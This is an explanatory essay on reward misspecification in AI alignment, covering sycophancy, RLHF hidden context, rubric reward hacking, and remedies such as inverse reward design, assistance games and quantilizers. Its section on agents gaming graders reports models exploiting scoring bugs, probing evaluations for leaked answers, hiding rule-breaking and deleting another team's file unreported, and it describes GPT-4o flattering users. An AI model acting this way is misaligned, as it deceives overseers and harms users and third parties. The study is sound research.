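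Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by what the person said they wanted. The new top ten were less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's top ten. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A ranking that follows each user's wishes can therefore still leave out something that matters to other people.

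The audit covered only a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on people's hostility to the other party. The audit is therefore good evidence about which tweets the algorithm selected, but much weaker evidence about lasting harm.

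### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure.

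OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 1 point higher on thumbs-up. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, flattery changes the total by −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2, and training discourages it. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the change is −0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1, and training encourages it. The signals are the same in both cases, and only the weights differ. On OpenAI's account, then, the training reward resembled a tradeoff proxy with bad weights more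 than a subset proxy.

The clearest omission was in OpenAI's launch evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged it. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers and launched the model.

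The short time span of the feedback was also part of the problem. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's initial explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users give a thumbs-up based on how an answer feels when it arrives, so the rating can't capture what a month of flattery does to their judgment.

OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment and published no measurements with it, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI also wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference", a difficulty that better weights would not remove.

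### What a reward model doesn't know about its raters

Companies that train chatbots commonly show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to fit a **reward model**, usually a neural network that scores each response, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model receives the request and the response, but no information about the rater.

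*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term **hidden context** for anything that affects raters' judgments but is not an input to the reward model. It gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The developer asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

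Some numbers show where the information gets lost. Suppose 80% of users are well off, and that reading about the grant instead of essay tips costs each of them 1 unit of utility but gains each poorer student 20. Mentioning the grant is then worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per student on average. But the raters say only which response they prefer. The standard statistical model assumes that response a beats response b with probability

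e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

where r is the score from the reward model. Essay tips win 80% of the comparisons, so the best fit puts their score ln 4 ≈ 1.39 above that of the grant. The 20 units appear nowhere in the data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted in this way ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it scores 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so it scores 70%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A. If the developer had never included C, A would have ranked first.

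Raters can exploit this. If the 60% who favour A pretend to like B least, B's average drops to 40% and A wins. More data would not fix any of these problems, because the proof already assumes an unlimited number of comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a real dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which they knew the hidden variable. Some raters had instructions to prefer helpful and honest responses, and others to prefer responses that did not comply with harmful requests. A reward model trained on all the data cannot distinguish the two groups. The researchers trained a model that estimates a range of possible scores for each response, and its estimates were more uncertain where the two instructions conflicted. The method can therefore reveal that a variable is missing even when the training data does not identify it.

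The definition of hidden context also covers random mistakes by the raters, so not all hidden context is something people care about. In the Pell Grant case the missing variable does matter, but it describes the person judging the response, so a longer list of the response's qualities would never include it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, separates the question of whose interests count from whether the objective is accurate and whether people can monitor the system. A system can have an accurate objective and be open to monitoring, and still serve one group at the expense of another.

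### Reward models and checklists

The best-known experiment on optimising a reward model too hard is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on the labels it produced. When they optimised a language model's responses for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, but the large model's score for the same responses rose at first and then fell.

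Mismeasurement alone can make quality rise and then fall, although people often cite this curve as evidence of missing variables. Both kinds of reward model received the same requests and responses as input, but the smaller ones had learned only to approximate the large one's scores.

Developers now often replace the single score with a rubric, a checklist written for each request. Another language model acts as the grader and decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

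R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the grader thinks the response meets it and 0 if not. If three criteria have weights 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets only the first and third earns 0.7. The same curve shows up here. *Rubric Dropout*, a study from August 2026, compares the rubric reward with an independent measure of quality: *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that quality rises, peaks and declines while the rubric reward keeps improving.

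Rubrics let researchers test for mismeasurement and omission separately. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader. To find mismeasurement, they gave the same responses and rubrics to a panel of three more capable models. The grader and the panel had the same criteria, so any disagreement had to come from how they applied them.

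With the weak grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Typical mistakes were giving credit to a response that did only one of two required things or only touched on the right topic. Mismeasurement starts to become gaming here, because a growing share of the new credit from the weak grader came from its errors.

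To test for omitted variables, Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with and without the rubric. Even when the model had been trained with a strong grader, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a case of this kind in which the rubric-based grader preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests, while judges without a rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. Completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but conciseness had fallen by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

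About 90% of the rubric's weight in that case was on criteria that a response meets by containing something, such as the statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A longer response with more claims meets more of these criteria, and false claims elsewhere in the response usually don't lower its score. The missing variables were brevity and the accuracy of claims the rubric didn't cover. A better grader can't add them, because it would apply the same list more faithfully. However, the judges without the rubric were also language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence for this explanation as correlational.

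### How often agents game their graders

Gaming is easiest to see when an AI agent can run code and reach the program that scores it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes agents that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code instead of solving the problem. It reports that the agents understood what users wanted and disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

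The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it has since found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In *最新安全评估报告*, the Chinese technology journalist 茄子 (2026) gives rates for five models on cybersecurity tasks, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models searched the internet for existing solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the evaluation software for leaked answers. They did not always admit to breaking the rules when researchers asked.

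Newer models differ far more widely. The security company Gray Swan ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and published the results in December 2026 in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the design and gives further results. These are some of the rates:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
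|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the highest and lowest scores is too large for such a margin to explain. Every model faced the same scenarios, so the existence of a loophole in the scoring evidently doesn't determine whether a model will use it.

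Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than gaming as defined here. It includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This case is closer to omission than to gaming, because the agent actually freed the space but ignored the other team's needs, much as the airport car ignores comfort.

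### Considerations that nobody stated

Language models learn much of what people care about from an enormous amount of human writing, without anyone listing it. For example, a passenger who asks one to plan the fastest route to the airport hardly needs to add that nobody should get hurt. The usual argument from omission assumes that a system ignores whatever its designers fail to mention, so it fits language models less well than it fit programs with a short formula for an objective.

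Language models do not always ignore a variable that has been left unstated. In the rubric experiments, judges without a rubric marked responses down for faults that the rubric's writers had not listed, so the relevant standards were already available in the models. In most of Gray Swan's runs, the models with low rates of cheating also passed up shortcuts that would have completed the task.

But a model can represent a consideration without acting on it. METR's agents could tell that users would object to their behaviour, and cheated anyway. They had information about the missing variable but lacked a strong enough tendency to act on it, so a longer description of what users want would not necessarily have changed their behaviour.

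Training can also weaken considerations that a model already acts on. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their model gave more concise and more accurate answers before they trained it on the rubrics. It had acquired those qualities in earlier training, and lost some of them when the researchers optimised it for rubrics that left them out.

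## Can the missing variables be supplied, or the damage limited?

Employers, like AI designers, usually can't specify everything they want. A contract that pays a worker for every box carried across a room probably won't mention the vase in the way, yet nearly every worker walks around it. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) note that economists and legal scholars have known for decades that complete contracts are usually impossible to write. People can't foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify everything. Reward functions leave things out for much the same reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield advise designers to expect omissions and plan for them.

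Researchers have proposed several ways to supply the missing variables, or to limit the damage if they stay missing. These remedies work to the extent that the knowledge missing from the objective already exists in a form a machine can use, such as records of human behaviour.

### Holding the other variables still

The most direct remedy is to forbid the machine from changing anything its objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in their model. If every omitted variable keeps its starting value, and the proxy scores the remaining variables as people would, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

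Take the recommender again, where the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Suppose ad revenue and engagement quality start at 3, diversity at 7 and community well-being at 1, for a true utility of 14. If diversity and well-being stay where they are, their squares use 50 of the 100, and the system can use the other 50 to raise revenue and engagement to 5 each. True utility rises to 18. It can't reach the maximum of 20, because that would require giving up some diversity for more well-being.

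To get there, the designer has to change the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell choose the new proxy using each variable's sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it. In this example, a variable at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Well-being has the highest sensitivity, at 0.5, and diversity the lowest, at 0.07. The designer makes these two variables the new proxy and holds revenue and engagement fixed. The system then trades diversity for well-being until both are at 5, and true utility reaches 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this step leads to the best possible state, given compactness and some assumptions about the shapes of the utility and cost functions.

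A weaker guarantee applies to a machine that can't hold any variables fixed. If the proxy contains the most sensitive variables, true utility rises with it as long as the world stays close to its starting state. Once the world moves further away, the designer has to choose the proxy again. The machine must work slowly enough for people to keep up, and it must never waste resources. If it might wipe out all diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the designer can do no better than switch it off at once.

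Neth objects that this remedy requires people to measure things they couldn't measure. The recommender's designer left out well-being because it was hard to measure, but the second step of the example adds it to the objective. Over time, any variable may become the most or least sensitive, so the designer must be able to measure all of them. Working out the sensitivities also requires knowledge of true utility, and someone with that knowledge would have little need for a proxy. Even holding a variable fixed is difficult, because nobody can check that an unmeasured variable has stayed fixed.

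Some researchers therefore try to limit a machine's overall effect on the world, which requires no list of variables. But a machine has to change the world to be useful, and some side effects are worth accepting. In one of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's variations, the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, and nobody cares about a broken vase. A general penalty on impact would still penalize the machine for breaking it.

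### Treating the objective as evidence

Engineers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a machine should treat the function as evidence of what its designer wants in those situations, and remain uncertain about the rest. Their method, **inverse reward design**, starts from a range of candidates for the true reward function. It assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in their tests, so that

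P(written function | true function) ∝ e^(βV),

where V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written function produces in the tests, and β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate.

In the paper's main example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, and her tests contain none. Possible objectives that differ only in how they score lava lead to the same behaviour in those tests, so the function she wrote is equally good evidence for all of them. The robot can infer that dirt is better than grass, but it stays uncertain about lava.

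Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot safe. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, and crossing a square of lava changes the score by −10, 0 or +1, with equal probability. A direct route takes six steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes ten steps and avoids it. The direct route scores −16, −6 or −5, for an average of −9, and the detour always scores −10. A robot that maximised the average would still cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route whose worst possible score is highest, which is the detour.

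In simulations, their robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written function literally. This was true even when the robot received only 50 raw numbers about each square and had no category for lava. It did less well when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. In that case, the behaviour it had to learn from depended on the classifier's categories. These are not a weighted sum of the raw numbers, so the robot had more difficulty identifying where it should be uncertain.

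So the designer doesn't always have to name the missing variable, but at least one of the candidate reward functions must be close to the true one. All the candidates in these experiments are weighted sums of the robot's inputs, and if those inputs were just colour values, probably no weighted sum would represent what the engineer wants. The cautious robot also avoids everything unfamiliar, including things the engineer would like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases.

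Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* builds this kind of communication into the machine's task. In an **assistance game**, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's payoff, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible payoff function and updates these probabilities as it observes the person's behaviour.

This gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine waits for approval and the person stops the plan whenever it is bad, the average rises to 6. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, the average is 6 − 10e, so waiting is still better as long as e is below 0.4.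 A machine that is certain about the plan gains nothing by waiting.

According to Russell, a machine in an assistance game will also generally avoid changing aspects of the world whose value it doesn't know. This would do much of what impact limits are meant to do, while still letting the machine break a vase once it has learned that nobody minds. But if the machine starts out assigning zero probability to people caring about something, no amount of evidence will convince it that they do.

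The machine also needs a model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that the models in earlier work could differ significantly from real human behaviour. It instead trains a neural network to predict the rewards and the person's next actions. Even an accurate model of behaviour is compatible with many value functions. Russell identifies two other unsolved problems: how a machine should weigh the interests of different people, and how to keep it from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

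### Optimising less

When employers can't measure one task, they sometimes weaken the rewards for another that they can measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite teachers, who may do better work on a fixed salary than with a bonus for test scores, because the bonus would draw time away from creative problem solving. Similarly, a designer who can't reliably reward a car for being considerate in traffic may want to reward it less for speed.

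Another option is to stop the optimisation early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised proxies in 30,400 cases across a wide range of small simulated worlds. Each proxy mixed the true reward with a random one. In 19.3% of cases, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

Karwowski and colleagues use a geometric rule to decide when to stop training. In a small world, a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each action in each state, which we can picture as an arrow. Suppose the designer knows that the proxy's arrow points at most 30° away from the true one. As long as training changes the machine's behaviour in a direction within 60° of the proxy, that direction is within 90° of the true reward, so the true reward can't fall. Training stops when the next step would exceed the 60° limit. They prove that this method prevents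 the true reward from falling, but stopping early can also forgo gains from further training. The rule requires the designer to know roughly how wrong the proxy is.

Neth considers a less demanding rule, which is to stop when things start getting worse. OpenAI did something like this when it withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT after three days. But people may notice the damage late, or blame the machine for a decline that something else caused. The rule also requires that people be able to switch the machine off.

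A **quantilizer** limits optimisation in a different way, by choosing at random among the better options that people would ordinarily take. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the idea, which her institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Imagine that the airport car has records of 1,000 human drives and copies one of them. Its objective counts only minutes. One of the 1,000 drivers nearly hit a cyclist, which the passenger would have accepted 200 extra minutes to avoid, so the average unmeasured harm is 0.2 minutes per drive. In the worst case, that drive was also the fastest:

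| The car copies | Average trip in minutes | Unmeasured harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 1,000 drives | 31 | 0.2 | 31.2 |
| One of the fastest 100 | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| One of the fastest 10 | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| The fastest drive | 21 | 200 | 221 |

A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of human drives to the airport chooses any given drive at most ten times as often as people do, so its expected harm is at most ten times theirs. Human driving supplies the missing variables, because most people already avoid hurting anyone on the way. The designer only needs to know that ten times the average harm of ordinary drives would be acceptable.

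This protection weakens over a series of decisions. If the car makes ten separate choices, each from the top tenth, a particular sequence can be up to ten billion times as likely as with a human driver.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on a limit to how much good the unmeasured effects can do. Without that limit, the human drives could look harmless on average because enormous good done by some slow drivers offset enormous harm done by fast ones. A quantilizer selecting from the fast drives would then reproduce the harm without the good that had offset it.

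Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed objectives. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, and a system that fully optimised this reward leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than full optimisation on all three tasks. They did clearly better than imitation of the human demonstrations only on the hopping task, and only when they copied the top 1%. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation.

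### Making the list more carefully

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure that non-experts could follow to choose the variables. The designer writes down objectives for a task and keeps asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time", and "drive smoothly" becomes "minimize passenger discomfort". The designer then looks for measurable outcome variables that capture these more fundamental objectives, such as trip time in seconds.

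The next step removes redundant variables. The designer draws a graph of which variables cause which, and an algorithm finds a minimal set that covers them all. A variable is covered if it is in the set or if all its causes are covered. If the graph is missing causes, the algorithm can therefore remove a variable that the objective needs. Shi and Knox note that trip time and collisions affect each other, and they remove this cycle by treating trip time as the cause. If the designer listed no other cause of collisions, trip time alone would cover them, and the car's objective would again include only trip time.

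Finally, the designer answers questions that determine the weights. Suppose a passenger prefers a 30-minute trip with a peak jerk of 2 to a 20-minute trip with a peak jerk of 8. Avoiding 6 units of jerk is worth more than 10 minutes to the passenger, so avoiding one unit is worth more than 1.67 minutes. If the passenger would accept a peak jerk of 5 instead of 2 to save the same 10 minutes, avoiding one unit is worth less than 3.33 minutes. Further questions narrow the range, and the number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

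This is a promising way to fix a tradeoff proxy, whose weights are wrong, but it does less for a subset proxy, because questions about minutes and jerk won't reveal that the passenger also cares about cyclists. The method also chooses each question so that either answer is consistent with the earlier ones, so it would never detect a passenger whose preferences don't fit any weighted sum. Shi and Knox report no experiments. They assume that every fundamental objective has measurable proxies. If one doesn't, they suggest that designers consider redefining it, which risks replacing what people want with what designers can measure.

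### Relying on judgement

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also give the example of a contract for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. It doesn't need to specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, because courts and customs supply the missing terms. The worker with the boxes also knows that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for boxes has no implied terms to consult.

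Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that anyone could write all these norms into a machine, because they vary so much between communities and situations. The vase might be a sacred object, for example. They propose machines that predict whether a community would judge an action wrong in its context, and that count that judgement against the action. In 2018 this was mostly a plan for future research. Language models have since learned a great deal about such judgements from human writing.

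Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should act and why, relies on this knowledge. It leaves much to the model's judgement, as a contract leaves much to custom. Applying it requires already understanding ideas such as honesty and harm, so it doesn't codify human values and can be far shorter than a complete list of variables. But a model that understands the document may still not act on it, just as METR's agents cheated although they could tell that users would object.

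Human contracts also come with a way to settle disagreements about what they imply. If an employer and a worker can't agree on whether the vase mattered, they can go to court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether AI systems will need special legal institutions for the same purpose.

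## Do human preferences have the structure that a numerical function needs?

The remedies for missing variables mostly assume that there is a true utility function to recover, or at least approximate, but people's preferences may not fit a function. We could number the airport passenger's five trips from 1 to 5 only because the passenger could compare every pair and the preferences never formed a circle. Many people can't say which of two careers would be better for them, and some refuse to give up any safety for any amount of convenience. Whether a value function can represent these people's preferences depends on what a function requires.

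### What a representation theorem does

A **representation theorem** states conditions on someone's preferences and proves that, if the preferences meet them, some function ranks the options in the same order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A taxi ride with a 95% chance of catching the flight and a 5% chance of missing it is a lottery, and a certain outcome counts as one too. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list the theorem's four conditions, or axioms. In plain terms, they are:

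- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if a person prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when A is likely enough, and worse than B when C is likely enough.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.

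The proof builds the function from choices about risk, as with the parked car. The best outcome, catching the flight with all luggage, gets 1, and the worst, missing the flight, gets 0. Catching the flight but losing a suitcase gets 0.6 if the passenger finds it as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst.

Completeness and continuity help ensure that such a break-even gamble exists. Independence ensures that the passenger doesn't mind if we swap the lost suitcase for that gamble inside a larger lottery. A coin flip between losing the suitcase and missing the flight is therefore as good as a 30% chance of the best outcome, and its value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. In general, the value of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

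The function is unique except for its unit and zero point. Multiplying by 100 and adding 7 turns the values 1, 0.6 and 0 into 107, 67 and 7, which predict the same choices, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are different scales for the same temperatures. But squaring the original values would turn 0.6 into 0.36 and wrongly imply that the passenger would rather take a 50% chance of the best outcome than lose the suitcase for certain.

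The axioms don't restrict what a person wants. Someone who hopes to miss every flight can satisfy them, and so can the car that counts only minutes. Neth argues that obeying the axioms is too thin a guide to replace proxies, especially for anyone who sets goals for others. He is answering the suggestion that people who obey them will maximise their true utility even if nobody can write it down. An AI system that obeys the axioms maximises some function, but it could still kill everyone. Asking it to learn people's preferences as well doesn't avoid the difficulty, because under the theorem's conditions that is the same task as learning their utility functions.

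### Strict priorities

Suppose a passenger always prefers the safer of two trips, and cares about comfort only when the trips are equally safe. Economists call such preferences **lexicographic**, because words in a dictionary are ordered the same way, by the second letter only when the first letters match. These preferences are complete and transitive. But if safety and comfort can each take any real value, no real-valued function represents these preferences. Dean gives a short proof in *Utility Maximization 2*.

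Write (a, c) for a trip with safety a and comfort c, and suppose that a suitable function u exists. At every safety level a, the more comfortable trip is better, so

u(a, 2) > u(a, 1).

These two numbers mark the ends of an interval on the number line. Now take any higher safety level b. Even an uncomfortable trip at b beats a comfortable one at a, so

u(b, 1) > u(a, 2).

The whole interval for b therefore lies above the whole interval for a, so no two safety levels have overlapping intervals. Each interval contains a fraction, so we could pick a different fraction for every safety level. But there are as many safety levels as real numbers, and there are more real numbers than fractions, so u cannot exist.

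The proof requires a continuous scale of safety. If safety came in whole numbers and comfort ranged from 0 up to but not including 1, the sum of the two would rank all trips correctly. But the problem returns when trips involve risk. A passenger who won't accept even a tiny increase in the chance of a crash for any amount of comfort violates the continuity axiom, even if the only safety levels are "crash" and "no crash".

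A pair of numbers can represent preferences that a single number can't. For example, a machine could compare trips by safety first and consider comfort only to break ties. But exact ties almost never happen when safety varies continuously, so the machine would treat comfort much like an omitted variable and sacrifice any amount of it for the smallest gain in safety.

Probably few people have such preferences. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) discusses the idea that some values trump others, so that no amount of chocolate could be worth losing the use of even a little finger. Some moral theories treat duties this way and forbid lying whatever the benefit. More moderate theories allow a duty to be broken when enough is at stake, for example to prevent a nuclear holocaust. A large but finite penalty for breaking a duty may be enough to represent these moderate theories.

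Chang also describes an emergency doctor who could save more lives by working 20 hours a day instead of 16, but who spends some of those four hours on good meals. In Chang's view, the doctor has not misjudged the value of life. Anyone who takes a taxi to avoid a dull evening at home makes a similar trade, since every drive carries some risk. The lexicographic proof shows that some possible preferences cannot be represented by a numerical function, but it is weak evidence about the preferences people actually have.

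### The lawyer and the clarinettist

A more realistic difficulty is that people sometimes cannot rank two options at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a 1986 example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person has to choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career, say one with a small raise, would have to be better than the musical career, and that seems wrong.

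The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. It has three premises:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with the raise is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the raise is not better than the musical career.

No assignment of numbers can satisfy all three premises. If the two careers get different numbers, one of them is better, which contradicts the first premise. If they get the same number, then by the second premise the improved legal career gets a higher number than the musical career, which contradicts the third. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a pair of options a **preferential gap** when a person neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two identical umbrellas will take the one with a coin attached, but adding a coin to one of two careers won't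 settle the choice when there is a preferential gap between them.

Philosophers disagree about what explains such cases. Raz held that the careers are incomparable, so no relation of value holds between them. Chang argued in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that they are comparable, but through a fourth relation, which she calls being **on a par**. In her view, philosophers overlooked it because they assumed that values compare like real numbers, where one number must be greater than, less than or equal to another. On either view, no single function can represent how good the careers are.

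Chang supports parity with a chain of comparisons. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative either. Chang imagines a sequence of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. She thinks that a small difference in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, every sculptor in the sequence is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo.

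This argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, although removing all of them does. The argument's key premise may be as unreliable as the premise that one grain never makes a difference. Boot argues that the small-improvement argument supports Raz's incomparability and not a fourth relation.

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Some say that one career is better, or that they are exactly equal, but that we don't know enough to tell. A complete ranking might then still exist but be hard to specify. Others, including John Broome, hold that "better than" is vague, much as "bald" is. On this view, one career may be better than the other, or the two equally good, but nothing settles which. Many functions would then be acceptable ways of making "better" precise, and none would be uniquely correct.

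Włodek Rabinowicz separates values from preferences. In his account, one thing is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and two things are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either. Each person could then have complete preferences that a function represents, even if no single function represented what is good. A machine that learned the clarinettist's function would have learned one permissible ranking of the careers, and it would be a mistake to use that ranking to advise a lawyer.

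Whether people's actual preferences have this structure is partly an empirical question. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, experiments have found that people have incomplete preferences, so a utility function can at best approximate them.

### Several functions instead of one

A set of functions can represent preferences with gaps. The rule is that a person prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher number. Two functions with invented numbers are enough for Raz's example:

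| | Function that stresses security | Function that stresses music |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 7 | 5 |
| Lawyer with a raise | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Clarinettist | 5 | 7 |

Both functions rank the legal career with the raise above the same career without it. They differ on whether the legal career ranks above the clarinettist's, with or without the raise, as the argument requires. Someone who follows this rule turns down the legal career without the raise when the one with the raise is available, but may choose either the legal career with the raise or the clarinettist's career.

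Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention vectors, which score an option separately on each value, and intervals, which give it a range of scores. Intervals are compact, but they can lose information. Suppose one career beats another only if its whole range lies higher. Call the legal career L and the musical career M, and write L+ and M+ for slightly improved versions. We want L+ to beat L and M+ to beat M, while L+ doesn't beat M and M+ doesn't beat L. That would require

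top of L < bottom of L+ ≤ top of M < bottom of M+ ≤ top of L,

which is impossible, because it makes the top of L lower than itself. A set of functions has no such difficulty.

The usual argument against gaps is that they make people easy to exploit. Suppose someone has the legal career with the raise. They see no reason to refuse a swap for the musical career, and then no reason to refuse a swap for the legal career without the raise. They will then pay to get the raise back, which leaves them where they started but with less money. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson has used such arguments to defend all four axioms.

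Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer by citing work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen. A person can keep the gaps and avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. For example, after giving up the improved legal career, they would refuse the plain one. Their choices then depend on their history as well as on the options in front of them, which some people find odd but hardly seems irrational. Many decision theorists think rationality doesn't require complete preferences, only preferences whose gaps could be filled without contradiction.

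Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that gaps in preferences could even make AI systems safer. Imagine an assistant that earns 10 points for each easy request it satisfies and 4 for each hard one, and that maximises its total. It would gain by persuading users to make easier requests. The researchers propose an assistant with complete preferences about how to carry out any given series of requests, but with gaps between one series and another. It would work hard at whatever users asked for, and would have no consistent reason to influence what they asked. Nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into a large system.

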